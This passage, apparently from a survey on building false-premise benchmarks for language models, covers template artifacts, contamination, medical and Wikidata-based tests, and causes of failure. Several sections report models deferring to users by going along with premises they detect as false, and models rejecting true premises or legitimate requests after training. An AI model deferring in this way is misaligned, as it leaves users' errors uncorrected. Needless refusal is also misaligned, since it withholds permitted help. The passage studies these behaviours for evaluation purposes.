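| Llama 3 | 68% | 39% | 77% | 58% |
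| Always "false" | 75% | 0% | 100% | 50% |

The GPT models scored six points higher than the Claude models overall, but only one point higher when true and false statements count equally. They lead mostly because they answer "false" more readily, and "false" is usually the right answer on this test. The Llama 3 models, many of them small, scored below the trivial strategy overall, though the last column shows that they could tell true statements from false ones to some extent.

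Li and colleagues wanted to measure recall, and their method is reasonable for that purpose. But a model that correctly rejects the Lipitor statement might still accept the false premise when a user asks how much Lipitor the multivitamin contains. A designer could test this with the same triples, using the original statement as the knowledge check and the question as the false-premise item.

### False statements about real patients

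In *MediEval*, Qu and Färber (2025) add a patient's hospital record. The model reads a statement and part of the record, and has to decide whether the statement is medically true and whether the record supports it. Their program maps the drug codes in the records to RxNorm and the diagnosis codes to SNOMED CT, a large vocabulary for clinical findings and procedures, then uses UMLS to connect them. The full set has 37,144 items from 2,015 hospital admissions.

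For a patient with acid reflux who takes omeprazole, the four kinds of statement might be:

| | The record supports it, or seems to | The record doesn't support it |
|---|---|---|
| True | Omeprazole treats reflux | An antacid that the patient doesn't take treats reflux |
| False | Atenolol treats reflux (the patient takes it for something else) | Insulin treats reflux (the patient doesn't take insulin) |

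The atenolol statement is the most relevant one. Both names are in the record, so a model that relies on familiar words could easily accept it, and a tired doctor or a confused patient might make a similar mistake. But the model is still judging a stated claim. To test premises, the question would have to assume the claim, for example by asking how long the patient should stay on atenolol for reflux.

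After training on the task, 13 downloadable models classified between 59.3% and 73.9% of the statements correctly. Specialized medical models were no better overall than general ones, though they were among the best at spotting statements like the insulin one.

Qu and Färber also tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 without training them, and neither ever chose the label for statements like the atenolol one. Both also scored zero on statements like the insulin one. GPT-5 very likely knows that insulin isn't a reflux medicine, so the zeros may come from the instructions or from how the researchers read the answers. GPT-4o's figures are also inconsistent. The four kinds of statement are equally common, and GPT-4o got none of the false ones right and mistook 46.7% of the true but unsupported ones for supported ones. Its accuracy therefore can't exceed (100 + 53.3)/4, or about 38%, but the published figure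 is 49.3%. These results shouldn't be given much weight until somebody reruns the tests.

The labels look fairly good, since two people with medical training agreed on 194 of 200 sampled items. But all six disagreements were between the antacid kind and the atenolol kind, so they were about whether a statement was true. Recombining names from one patient's record, like other believable swaps, can accidentally produce a true statement.

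### Invented codes

*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could supply the correct SNOMED CT code for each clinical term in hospital discharge summaries.

Between 11% and 19% of the codes the models produced were not in the US edition of SNOMED CT. When each distinct code is counted once, the range is 19% to 55%, because the models repeated some real codes many times but rarely repeated an invented one. The problem was worst for short names of blood measurements, such as MCV. Some of the missing codes were outdated or came from other countries' editions, but most could never have existed, because the check digit at the end, which is calculated from the other digits, was wrong.

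When the researchers let the models choose from a list of codes retrieved from a database, the two Claude models each produced only one non-existent code and GPT-5.2 produced none. But with retrieval, the models found only about a quarter of the terms they should have coded, compared with 55% for the best model without it.

Born and colleagues work for Emtelligent, which sells a rival coding system, and they used its software to relabel part of the test data. They acknowledge that this makes the comparison with their own product unfair. That problem doesn't affect the count of non-existent codes, because anyone can check those codes against the published edition.

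None of these requests has a false premise. The terms are real and nearly all of them have codes, so the study measures whether a model can remember long numbers. A model could do badly at that and still know that Tylenol is acetaminophen. The results give test designers a reason to always take codes from the database rather than from a model's memory.

The check digit could also be used to make false-premise items. If a program changed the last digit of a real SNOMED code and asked which disease the new code refers to, the premise would be false in every edition, past or future, so nobody would have to verify it. But few patients ask about SNOMED codes, so the test would not much resemble the questions people ask chatbots.

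## Can the wording alone reveal that a question is a trap?

If every false-premise question in a test began with "Why" and every question with a true premise began with "When", a program could label them all correctly without knowing any facts. The first word would be a template artifact, a feature of the text that lets a program predict the label without knowing the fact that the premise gets wrong. Generated tests are prone to artifacts because a program makes thousands of questions the same way, so a quirk in the method can appear in all of them.

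### Where the clues come from

The simplest artifact is a sentence pattern that appears only in false-premise items. Yuan and colleagues filled their four prize templates only with false prizes, so anyone who recognizes one of these templates knows the label.

Swapping names in a finished sentence leaves other traces. The generator that Zhu and colleagues built produced "Is Czechoslovakia present in the work Czechoslovakia?" and a reference to Walt Disney's citizenship "in the Nepal", both of which look wrong before anyone checks a fact. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge*, used a rougher method. They took 3,000 real search questions, replaced a random noun in each with the name of an invented animal, food, medicine or the like, and kept the originals as valid questions. Many of the altered questions would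 probably make no sense even if the invented thing existed.

True triples can also produce odd questions. *Complex Sequential Question Answering* (2018) points out that Wikidata lists evaporation as an outflow of Dal Lake, which a template could turn into a strange question about what flows out of the lake. Odd wording is an artifact only to the extent that its frequency differs between true-premise and false-premise questions.

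The subject and object of a true statement often share a word. "The University of Michigan is in Michigan" repeats "Michigan", and the repetition disappears if a program replaces the state with Ohio. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* therefore dropped every triple whose subject and object shared a word, but near matches remained. One of its true statements gives Genichi Kawakami's first name as "Gen'ichi", and the false version gives it as "Angelo".

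A classifier given one statement at a time reached an AUROC of 0.85 on first names and 0.61 on "subclass of". AUROC is the chance that a classifier rates a random false statement as more likely to be false than a random true one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers knew about both problems and did not change the test set.

Mismatched types, such as a painting given as a place of death, are another clue. Replacing a name with one of the same type helps, but finer mismatches remain. In the same dataset, A. Boovaraghamoorthy belongs to the All India Anna Dravida Munnetra Kazhagam in the true version and to the National Socialist German Workers' Party in the false one. Both are political parties, but a reader who has never heard of him can still guess which is right.

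A question can also imply impossible dates. Wang and colleagues quote one from Syn-(QA)² that asks in which year Anne Frank gave birth to Johann Wolfgang von Goethe. Goethe was born in 1749 and Frank in 1929. The generator replaced Goethe's mother with a similar person, and Frank probably counted as similar partly because both women were born in Frankfurt. Daswani and colleagues measured similarity using eight properties, none of which is a date. A program could avoid such questions by skipping any candidate mother born after her child.

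### A lesson from an older kind of test

Researchers learned to look for artifacts, wording patterns that give away the answer, through work on natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether, given the first, the second must be true, might be true or must be false. For SNLI, the best-known dataset, crowd workers read a sentence and wrote a second one for each of these three labels. The second sentence alone should not be enough to determine the label.

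In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on only the second sentence of each pair. It labelled 67% of SNLI correctly, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a more varied successor, it scored about 53%. Workers asked to write a false sentence often added "no" or "nobody", or said that somebody was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. Sentences that might be true tended to be longer, which also helped the classifier.

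The workers may have picked up some of these habits from the instructions. The one example they saw turned two dogs in a field into "animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" became two of the strongest signs of a true sentence.

Gururangan and colleagues then split the test questions into those their classifier got right and those it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second, so its overall score of 86.5% overstated its ability. Deleting the easy questions wouldn't have fixed the dataset, because if every false sentence containing "no" disappeared, the word would become a sign that a sentence wasn't false. They suggested balancing such words across the labels instead.

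Researchers now commonly train a classifier on part of the input before trusting a dataset. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, did this with SelfAware, whose answerable and unanswerable questions come from different sources. A classifier that used only word counts reached an AUROC of 0.87 on SelfAware, compared with 0.59 on the Reddit questions in CREPE, where both kinds come from the same forum.

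This changed how Wagner interpreted the main experiment, which tested whether the internal activity of five models differed between the two kinds of question. Classifiers trained on that activity scored 0.97 to 0.99 on SelfAware, but only 0.69 to 0.73 on CREPE. Most of the high score on SelfAware came from how the dataset was built.

The parallel with chatbots isn't exact, because the language-inference models had trained on thousands of labelled examples and could learn from them that "nobody" meant "false". A chatbot taking a test for the first time has no such labels. It can still use clues that don't require them, such as bad grammar or an absurd combination of names. It could also use the other clues if it had been trained on questions from the same template family.

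### Hiding the names

The same check works on generated false-premise questions. A researcher can train a simple classifier on some of the questions and test it on the rest, hiding different parts of the text to see which parts contain clues.

| What the classifier sees | Example | What it can pick up |
|---|---|---|
| Neither name | Where in [object] did [subject] die? | Sentence patterns that favour one label |
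| The object only | Where in the *Mona Lisa* did [subject] die? | Wrong types, broken grammar, names that mostly appear in false items |
| Both names | Which year did Anne Frank give birth to Johann Wolfgang von Goethe? | Shared words, and names from different languages or periods |

The classifier should be too simple to encode the facts, particularly in the last row. Otherwise a high score could come from stored facts, such as who Goethe's mother was, rather than from the wording. Both versions of a question should also go in the same split, either training or test. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* is stricter and puts all questions about a relation in the same split, so a classifier can't learn something about birthplaces in training and reuse it in the test.

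With 1,000 balanced test questions, guessing gives 50%, plus or minus about 3 points. A score of 60% would be a clear sign of a leak, but a score of 50% is weaker evidence that there isn't one, because a classifier that counts words can miss a clue that depends on their order.

### What a minimal pair does and doesn't control

A rule that uses only the words shared by the two questions in a minimal pair must give both the same answer, so it gets one right and one wrong. It therefore scores exactly 50% across the whole test.

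This protection doesn't extend to the name that changes. "Where in New York City did John Lennon die?" and "Where in the *Mona Lisa* did John Lennon die?" form a minimal pair, but the changed name makes it obvious which is the trap.

Suppose that a model knows no facts about the people in a test and objects whenever two names look odd together. Let *a* be the share of false-premise items that look odd and *b* the share of sound items that do. With equal numbers of each, the model's accuracy is

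(*a* + 1 − *b*)/2.

If careless swaps make 80% of the false-premise items look odd, and 10% of the sound items look odd because Wikidata contains things like the lake and its evaporation, the model scores 85%. If the designer chooses more believable names, so that only 20% of the false-premise items look odd, the same model scores 55%, even though every item in both tests belongs to a minimal pair.

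It's debatable whether spotting an absurd premise should count as cheating. Rejecting the *Mona Lisa* takes some knowledge of what paintings are, and a reply that compared the dates would help a user who asked about Anne Frank's son. But people who misremember where Lennon died are much more likely to say Liverpool than something absurd, so an 85% score earned by spotting absurdities is poor evidence that the model would correct their mistakes.

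How often each name appears can also be a clue. Suppose 20% of the people in a test really died in New York City, and the program draws its false cities evenly from a list of 500. New York will then appear in 20% of the sound questions and 0.2% of the false ones. A question that names it is sound about 99% of the time, and a model could do well on those questions just by assuming that famous places are correct answers.

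Shuffling the true objects among the subjects would remove this clue, because each city would appear equally often in true and false claims. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* partly does this by always taking the false object from another subject with the same relation. The resulting pair isn't always believable, though. One of its false claims is that HMCS *Windflower*, a Canadian warship, is operated by the Kentucky State Fair.

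### The same facts in different words

A designer can also put the same triples into new templates and see whether the scores change. On Yuan and colleagues' film questions, Llama-2-13B's accuracy averaged about 24% but ranged from 0.8% to 52.1% depending on the template. The usual formula, which treats all 4,004 questions as independent, gives a standard error of 0.7 points. If we treat the four templates as a sample of the ways people might ask, the standard error is about 13 points. Adding ten templates would reduce this error much more than adding another thousand films.

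A large spread doesn't prove an artifact, because some templates may draw more attention to the false fact than others. Running the sound items through the same templates helps separate these explanations. Suppose a model objects to 70% of false premises and 60% of true ones with one template, and to 30% and 20% with another. The second template makes the model less inclined to object, but no worse at telling false premises from true ones. If objections to false premises fell to 30% while objections to true ones stayed at 60%, the wording would have changed what the model notices.

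### Models that always give the same answer

Some models barely respond to the content of the question. On Syn-(QA)², with four examples in the prompt, Flan-T5 tended to answer "no" and scored 49% on single-fact questions and 48% on multi-hop ones. Llama-2-70B, which called nearly everything false, scored about the same. Google's PaLM-2 also leaned towards "no", but it scored only 14% on the multi-hop questions. Giving the same answer every time would score higher than that on balanced pairs, so many of its replies were probably unusable.

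The templates don't explain Llama-2's behaviour, because it had the same bias on the natural questions in (QA)², where it scored 49%. The labelling task may explain more of it. Daswani and colleagues had Llama-2 answer a sample of 100 single-fact questions, half of them without a false premise, instead of labelling them. They judged 79% of the replies acceptable.

The prompt also contained clues. Its two examples of false premises were about when Julius Caesar conquered Australia and what colour the invisible cloak in *Harry Potter* is, while the examples with sound premises were about the location of the Eiffel Tower and the author of *Romeo and Juliet*. These examples could reasonably lead a model to treat only absurd questions as having false premises, which would not help it detect a made-up family tie between two Bollywood actors. The examples had mixed effects. GPT-4 rose from 50% to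 60% on single-fact questions, while GPT-3.5 fell from 62% to 46% on multi-hop ones.

A single prompt can't show whether a model tends to reject things or just favors the word "yes" or "no". Llama-2-70B rejected questions by answering "yes", meaning that they contained a false assumption. On Zhu and colleagues' yes/no questions, the 13-billion-parameter version rejected facts by answering "no". This suggests that the models tend to reject things rather than favor either word, although they differ in size. A designer could check by asking in half the prompts whether the question has a false premise, and in the other half whether all its premises are true.

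A habit of answering "no" can make a weak model look strong. On the art questions with the most confusing replacements, Llama-2-13B correctly answered "no" 87.6% of the time and GPT-4 87.4%. But Llama-2-13B also answered "no" to 81% of the true facts, compared with 35% for GPT-4. A model that answered "no" at random 81% of the time would score about 81% on the questions with replacements, less than seven points below GPT-4.

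More recent small models do much the same when asked to check a premise. Wang and colleagues turned 300 pairs from Syn-(QA)² into statements and asked models to label each one true or false, with no reference material:

| Model | False premises rejected | True premises accepted | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 98.0% | 9.0% | 53.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 96.3% | 15.0% | 55.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.0% | 22.7% | 59.3% |
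| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92.3% | 26.0% | 59.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.3% | 74.0% | 83.2% |

Gemini ties for last place on false premises but is far ahead overall. The small models' answers do depend partly on the content, however. When the researchers gave Gemma the four most relevant Wikipedia passages, it accepted 43% of the true premises and still rejected 95% of the false ones. Gemma must therefore reject some premises because it can't confirm them, and Syn-(QA)² is full of obscure facts.

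### Letting a model write the questions

A language model can word every question differently, which removes the handful of fixed patterns. But it also tends to favor certain phrasings, and these become artifacts if they differ between true-premise and false-premise questions. This can easily happen when the prompt indicates which version is false.

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* describes this problem in another of its datasets, for which Claude rewrote harmful requests and wrote a harmless twin for each. The median pair differed by seven words, which left plenty of room for a pattern. During generation, the researchers tracked words, such as "never", that kept appearing on only one side, and had later pairs use them on the other. Gururangan and colleagues recommended this kind of balancing, and here it was done while the data was still being written.

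Zhu and colleagues avoided the problem in a simpler way. GPT-4 saw only the true triple, so any quirk of style appears in both the true and false versions. However, a substituted name occasionally doesn't fit the sentence, as in "the Nepal". It might be better to have the model write each question with two blanks, knowing only what types of name will go in them, and then have a program fill in both versions. The wording would still be recognizably GPT-4's, and the three fixed examples it saw for each subject area could narrow its style further, much as the example of dogs in a field did for the crowd workers. Even if the wording doesn't reveal the labels, a model's performance on these questions may be a poor guide to how it handles questions written by people.

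Model-written items also need to be checked for errors. A language model wrote 800 pairs of possible and impossible maths problems for *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*. The researchers varied the phrasing of both kinds and checked that length didn't predict the label in any of the 16 categories, but earlier versions still included 16 mislabelled problems about limits and three faulty ones about derivatives.

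### Repairing FalseQA

Questions written by people have defects too. The same researchers had to repair FalseQA's 687 pairs of test questions before using them. The worst fault was a question about lighting and putting out a fire at the same time, which appeared twice with opposite labels, so giving the same answer both times was wrong once. They reworded the copy labelled sound, and acknowledge that this was their own edit and doesn't restore what the annotator meant.

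The other repairs look trivial. They added missing question marks, changed some full stops to question marks, straightened curly quotation marks, removed double spaces and capitalized "i" in two questions. But these faults could matter if, say, annotators left out more question marks in the false versions than in the true ones, because a trained classifier would quickly learn the pattern. The cleaning notes don't break the faults down by label.

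After the repairs, length predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.526. With 687 questions on each side, that is close enough to 0.5 to be chance. Liu and colleagues describe FalseQA's sound questions as coming "from the same templates" as the false ones, and the annotators changed as few words as possible, so few phrasing clues may remain.

The cleaning couldn't remove the larger clue, which is that FalseQA's errors are meant to be obvious. A model that objects to odd combinations should therefore do very well on it. Other users may not get the repairs. FalseQA has no explicit licence, so the researchers released a script that downloads and cleans the file instead of the cleaned file, and anyone who uses the original still gets the fire question with both labels.

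## Does it matter if the model has already seen the facts or the questions?

"Where in Liverpool did John Lennon die?" has been online since 2024, so newer models may have trained on it. Whether that spoils the test depends on what the training text contained:

- **The fact.** A model needs to have read that Lennon died in New York City, or it can't correct the user. Researchers want this kind of exposure, and the knowledge check is there to confirm it.
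- **The item.** A model that trained on the Liverpool question and its label can repeat the verdict without using the fact.
- **The family.** A model that trained on thousands of questions of the form "Where in X did Y die?", most of them traps, can learn to object to that sentence whatever the names are.

Models have often already seen the questions in older tests. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) classed 27.7% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used exam-style test, as contaminated in one large collection of web text. Questions from newer tests are absent at first but gradually appear in later collections. The effect of exposure may fade, however. In experiments for *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), test questions that appeared four times in the training data had less effect the longer training went on.

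### Learning the pattern without seeing the question

The best evidence on families of questions comes from reasoning puzzles. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, rewrote half of the MuSR puzzle set and trained Olmo 3, an open model, on the rewritten versions. Its accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, and it rose just as much on the half they had left out. Its accuracy on a related set of detective puzzles stayed at about 28%. That is weak evidence that the gain was narrow, because 28% is close to guessing and the puzzles may have been too hard.

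At a more realistic rate of four rewritten versions of each puzzle per 10,000 training examples, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half than the same models trained on clean data. Part of Olmo 3's gap arose because the clean version got worse. But rewritten puzzles from another set, ZebraLogic, hardly helped. Standard filters offer little protection, since none removed more than 6.5% of the rewritten test problems found in Olmo's training data.

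Models can probably learn the shared pattern in generated false-premise questions more easily than the one in MuSR puzzles, because the generated questions often differ only in the names they contain. After Chen and colleagues trained two models to refuse flawed drug-name requests, the models also refused flawed requests about new drugs and some legitimate requests.

### Swapping drug names in medical exams

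Some of the same researchers had earlier used drug names to look for contamination. In *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024) replaced generic drug names with brand names in questions from two medical exam sets, MedQA and MedMCQA. Physicians removed questions where the swap changed the meaning. The resulting dataset, RABBITS, has 378 questions from MedQA and 348 from MedMCQA.

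A model with sound medical knowledge should do equally well whether a question uses a drug's brand name or its generic name. Across 23 models, accuracy fell by about 4 points on average when the names were swapped. Llama 3 70B dropped from 76.6% to 69.7% and GPT-4o from 90.4% to 87.4%. Yet the larger models could match over 97% of the brand and generic names when asked directly.

Gallifant and colleagues suspected that the models had memorized the original questions. They searched Dolma, a public collection of training text, for short sequences from each test and found matches for 99.2% of MedQA and 34.1% of MedMCQA. If one shared phrase counted as a match, these figures overstate how much of each test is in Dolma, because a long exam question almost certainly shares a phrase with something in its three trillion tokens.

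The results also don't fit the explanation very well. If new names disrupt memorized answers, scores should fall more on MedQA, the more contaminated set, but the average drop was 2.4 points on MedQA and 5.4 on MedMCQA. The researchers suggest that contamination explains this difference too, and point to a model trained only on Dolma that lost nothing on MedQA and 3 points on MedMCQA. Perhaps models can still answer a thoroughly memorized question after the names change. But that model scored only 31% on MedQA, where guessing gives 25%, so it can't have memorized many answers and its score had little room to fall. Some of the other scores are hard to believe, such as 97% for GPT-3.5, well ahead of GPT-4o.

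The fine-tuned models provide better evidence. One fine-tuned version of Llama 3 8B scored 85% on the original questions, 25 points more than the ordinary version. With the drug names swapped, its lead fell to 17 points, so about a third of the improvement depended on the original names.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and later work suggests another reason for the drop. Many generic names have an ending, such as "-pril" or "-olol", that shows the type of drug, but most brand names don't. In Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026), researchers replaced parts of drug names with meaningless strings. For 51% to 59% of the drugs, Olmo 3's answers about the real name barely differed from its answers about a made-up one. For another 12% to 18%, the answers seemed to depend on the ending. *What's in a Name?* (2026) found that models also tend to accept invented drugs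 as real if their names have real endings.

Swapping in brand names removes this clue, but it also replaces common words with rare ones. The typical generic name in RABBITS appeared about 137,000 times in Dolma, and the typical brand name about 700 times. Either change could lower scores even if the model hasn't memorized any questions. The endings of generic names are also a problem for knowledge checks, because a model can use them to identify a drug's type without having read anything about the drug.

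### Have models memorized tests built from Wikidata?

Nobody seems to have measured this for false-premise questions, but there are studies of ordinary ones. Gashkov, Perevalov and colleagues (2025), in *SPARQL Query Generation with LLMs*, had 11 models turn questions into Wikidata queries. When the prompt supplied the necessary codes, the best score was 61% on QALD-9-plus, a well-known question set, and 15% on MCWQ, a rarely used one. The researchers then replaced Wikidata's codes with arbitrary numbers. Some models wrote the real codes anyway, and did so much more often on QALD-9-plus than on MCWQ (32% and 2% for Mistral Large).

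Gashkov and colleagues attribute the gap to memorization. But many MCWQ questions are more complicated, which could also explain the gap, and a model that writes a real code has seen Wikidata but not necessarily the question set. Without any codes in the prompt, Mistral Large answered only 30 of 471 QALD-9-plus questions correctly, and every other model did worse. Models that had memorized the official queries should have answered more of them.

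*AntiLeakBench* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) used Wikidata facts that changed on a known date, such as Lionel Messi's move from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami. Each question came with a Wikipedia article containing the answer. Most models did worse on changes after their training data ended, though some models' scores began to fall earlier. Mistral Nemo's share of correct choices fell from 91.0% to 85.5%, while its share of outdated choices rose from 6.4% to 13.3%.

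Wu and colleagues call the higher scores on older facts a sign of contamination. However, the questions were newly generated, so the models could have seen the facts and the articles before, but not the questions. Such exposure spoils a test of reading, but researchers want it in a false-premise test.

### New names don't fix an old template

The obvious response to leaked test questions is to generate new ones. *MedPhysBench* (2026), a medical physics test, uses generators and a secret key to produce its 1,200 items. If those items leak, the same generators can produce a different set from a new key.

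For a false-premise test, this would replace Lennon and Liverpool with another person and city, so a memorized answer about Lennon would no longer help. But a model that has learned to object to questions of the form "Where in X did Y die?" will object to the new question too. Its score won't fall, and the designer may wrongly conclude that nothing leaked.

The new triples shouldn't describe very recent events, either. A model that has never read about Messi's move can't correct a user who gets it wrong, and supplying the article turns the question into a reading comprehension test. Long-established facts that no published test question has used are a better choice. A dated copy of Wikidata is still useful because it records what the generator treated as true, but it doesn't stop anyone from training on the questions.

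Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *KGHaluBench*, go further and build the questions at test time. Their program picks a random Wikidata entity and three facts about it, then asks for an overview of about 200 words that includes those facts. For Robin Williams, they might be occupation, birthplace and children. Each of 25 models answered 150 questions in each of ten runs. Since the questions vary, the program adjusts for difficulty:

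adjusted accuracy = accuracy × (difficulty of this run's questions ÷ average difficulty).

A model that gets 60% on questions 5% harder than average therefore receives 63%. GPT-5 did best, with 65.6%.

KGHaluBench uses one fixed, public template. This does little harm because its questions have true premises, so a model that recognizes the template still has to give Robin Williams's birthplace correctly. In a false-premise test, a model may pass just by recognizing the template. Building questions at test time also leaves no time for a person to check that each premise is false, so a generator would have to rely on relations that have only one correct answer.

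### Keeping the questions private

Designers can keep some templates secret. *The Mighty ToRR* (2025), a test of reasoning about tables, presents each example in 35 formats, on the assumption that memorization depends on exact phrasing. A model that had memorized only one format would score about 3% on that example. Changing the wording should work against memorized sentences, but the MuSR results suggest that models can also learn from rewritten versions, so a secret template that closely resembles a published one may offer little protection.

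Test questions are also hard to keep secret once testing begins. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual test, publishes only sample items that it never scores. But testing a company's model still means sending the real items to that company, so M-GATE's designers ask for terms that forbid training on those items where the provider offers them.

Public datasets have weaker protections. Daswani and colleagues planned to release Syn-(QA)² in a password-protected archive, which stops automated crawlers but not a person who reposts the unpacked file. MedPhysBench includes a canary, a unique string that marks any document containing it as unsuitable for training, but this works only if developers filter out those documents. Gallifant and colleagues withheld their altered questions and offered a public leaderboard instead.

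*Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) also describes publishing the questions but hiding the answers. That would achieve little here, since anyone can look up where Lennon died and work out the label.

Models with web search can find a test even if they never trained on it. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes search results that reveal the test's name, pages that reveal the question's context, and pages that give the answer. A search for Lennon's death in Liverpool could lead to the paper that uses it as an example of a false premise.

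### A two-by-two check

To find out what kind of exposure has affected a score, a designer can combine old and new triples with old and new templates:

| | Old template | New template |
|---|---|---|
| Old triple | Where in Liverpool did John Lennon die? | I'm writing about John Lennon's death in Liverpool. What part of the city was it in? |
| New triple | Where in London did George Harrison die? | I'm writing about George Harrison's death in London. What part of the city was it in? |

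"Old" means published before the model's training ended. The numbers below are invented. They show the percentage of false premises a model might correct, assuming it would correct 70% without any special exposure to the facts or the questions.

| What the model has seen | Old triple, old template | New triple, old template | Old triple, new template | New triple, new template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
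| Nothing from the test | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| The exact items | 90 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| The template family | 90 | 90 | 70 | 70 |
| More about the old facts | 90 | 70 | 90 | 70 |

If we regenerate only the triples and keep the template, we can compare the first two columns to find memorized items. This comparison can't show whether a model has learned the template, because such a model scores 90% in both columns.

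The result in the last row has two possible causes. The old facts may be more famous, or the model may have learned from the published test that Lennon's death in Liverpool is a false claim and can apply this however the question is worded. If knowledge checks on the old and new facts give similar results, the second cause becomes more likely.

Real results would probably be mixed. For example, the four scores, from left to right, might be *a* = 92, *b* = 80, *c* = 74 and *d* = 70. The template adds *b* − *d* = 10 points and the old facts add *c* − *d* = 4. Together these predict a score of 84 for the published items, so the remaining 8 points (*a* − *b* − *c* + *d*) suggest that the model memorized items. With 1,000 questions in each group, the margin of error on those 8 points is about 5 points. With 300 it is about 9, which is too large to detect the effect.

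This comparison can mislead if the new template is simply harder, as some of Yuan and colleagues' film templates were. It helps to use several templates of each kind and to run the same four groups on a model trained before the test came out. If the older model also does 10 points better with the old templates, exposure isn't the reason for the gap. Each group also needs questions with true premises, to catch a model that objects to everything.

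### False statements in training data

Publishing a test also puts false statements online, where developers may collect them as training text. Daswani and colleagues gave this as a reason for their archive. They worried that errors in their labels could make future models more confident about false claims.

Even correct labels may not help much. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes how researchers published information about a made-up condition and chatbots presented it as real. Mind Matters, a technology news site, reports that the papers about this condition, "bixonimania", openly stated that they were made up and thanked a professor at "The Starfleet Academy". Chatbots began repeating the claims within weeks. That speed suggests web search more than training, since companies usually take longer to train and release a model,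 but the papers could still enter training data later.

Questions like the one about Lennon only imply a falsehood. Datasets of true and false statements are riskier because they state falsehoods outright, such as that the Kentucky State Fair operated a Canadian warship, and software that extracts the text may drop the label marking them false. Publishing a list of invented terms, such as the one in *PhantomBench*, undermines the test because a search of newer web text could then find every term.

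## Does a failure show missing knowledge, missed detection or deference to the user?

Even with correct labels, natural wording and no leaked questions, a false-premise test's score can be hard to interpret. Suppose a model answers "Where in Liverpool did John Lennon die?" by naming a hospital. It may not know where Lennon died, it may know but fail to compare that fact with the question, or it may detect the mismatch and go along with the user anyway.

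Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) explains it in terms of the claims a score can support. A low score on a false-premise test supports the claim that a model often leaves errors uncorrected, but it isn't enough on its own to show that the model defers to users.

Researchers sometimes infer the cause from the score alone. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) reports that a language model running on a user's own device confidently answered 69.1% of 110 false-premise questions and wrongly refused only 0.7% of 150 answerable ones. The paper attributes this to the model's failure to recognize which questions it shouldn't answer. That may be right, but a model that recognized the false premises and answered anyway could produce the same two percentages.

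### Why the cause matters

| Cause | Likely repair | Where users are most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Web search, more training data, or training to admit uncertainty | Obscure or recent subjects |
| Missed detection | A step that checks premises before answering | Any subject, including ones on which the model answers direct questions well |
| Deference | Changing what training rewards, or giving the model permission to disagree | Conversations with confident users who are wrong |

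Missing knowledge should become less of a problem as models learn more and search better, but deference to the user could remain even in a model that knows nearly everything. Deference would also make ordinary exams misleading as evidence of safety, because a model could pass a pharmacology test and still help a doctor carry out a plan based on a pharmacological mistake.

### Splitting the acceptance rate

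Let K mean that the model knows the fact that the premise contradicts. The acceptance rate is then

P(accept) = P(K)·P(accept | K) + P(not K)·P(accept | not K).

The first term covers false premises that the model had the knowledge to reject, and the second covers the rest. Two models can have the same total for very different reasons, as in this invented example:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
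| Facts the model knows | 50% | 90% |
| Acceptance when it knows the fact | 10% | 40% |
| Acceptance when it doesn't | 70% | 40% |
| Total acceptance | 5% + 35% = 40% | 36% + 4% = 40% |

If a search tool supplied every missing fact and nothing else changed, Model A would still accept 10% of the false premises and Model B 40%.

Missing knowledge only partly excuses Model A's failure. A model that hasn't learned where Lennon died can still answer that it can't confirm he died in Liverpool.

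The acceptance rate for known facts also has two parts. Let *q* be the chance that the model detects the contradiction, and *c* the chance that it goes along with the premise after detecting it. If it always accepts when it detects nothing, then

P(accept | K) = (1 − *q*) + *qc*.

Model B's 40% failure rate could mean that it misses 40% of the contradictions and corrects all the others (*q* = 0.6, *c* = 0). It could also mean that it detects every contradiction but stays silent about 40% of them (*q* = 1, *c* = 0.4). Telling the model to check every premise might completely fix the first problem but not help with the second.

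### The knowledge check

The usual way to rule out missing knowledge is a knowledge check, which keeps only the facts that a model gets right. In principle, this sets P(K), the probability that the model knows the fact, to 1, so if the model still accepts a false premise, there must be another cause.

Yuan and colleagues report that Llama-2-13B correctly answered 100% of the direct questions behind their film test, but only 24.3% of the false-premise versions. Its accuracy on false-premise questions about prizes was 4.8%. The smaller Llama 2 scored 46.5% on films and 14.4% on prizes.

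The 100% is a result of this selection. The 24.3% is the real finding, but the model didn't necessarily endorse the false date in the other 75.7% of its replies. The grading program looked for the true year, so a reply that described the plot without mentioning any year counted as a failure.

Yuan and colleagues provide stronger evidence from inside the models. They found that a few attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from one word to another, interfered with recall of the true fact when the question contained a false one. In the smaller Llama 2, they blocked five of these heads, about half a percent of all the model's heads, at the position of the false year. Accuracy on questions about films rose from 46.5% to 77.7%. When they blocked randomly chosen heads instead, accuracy was 46.2%.

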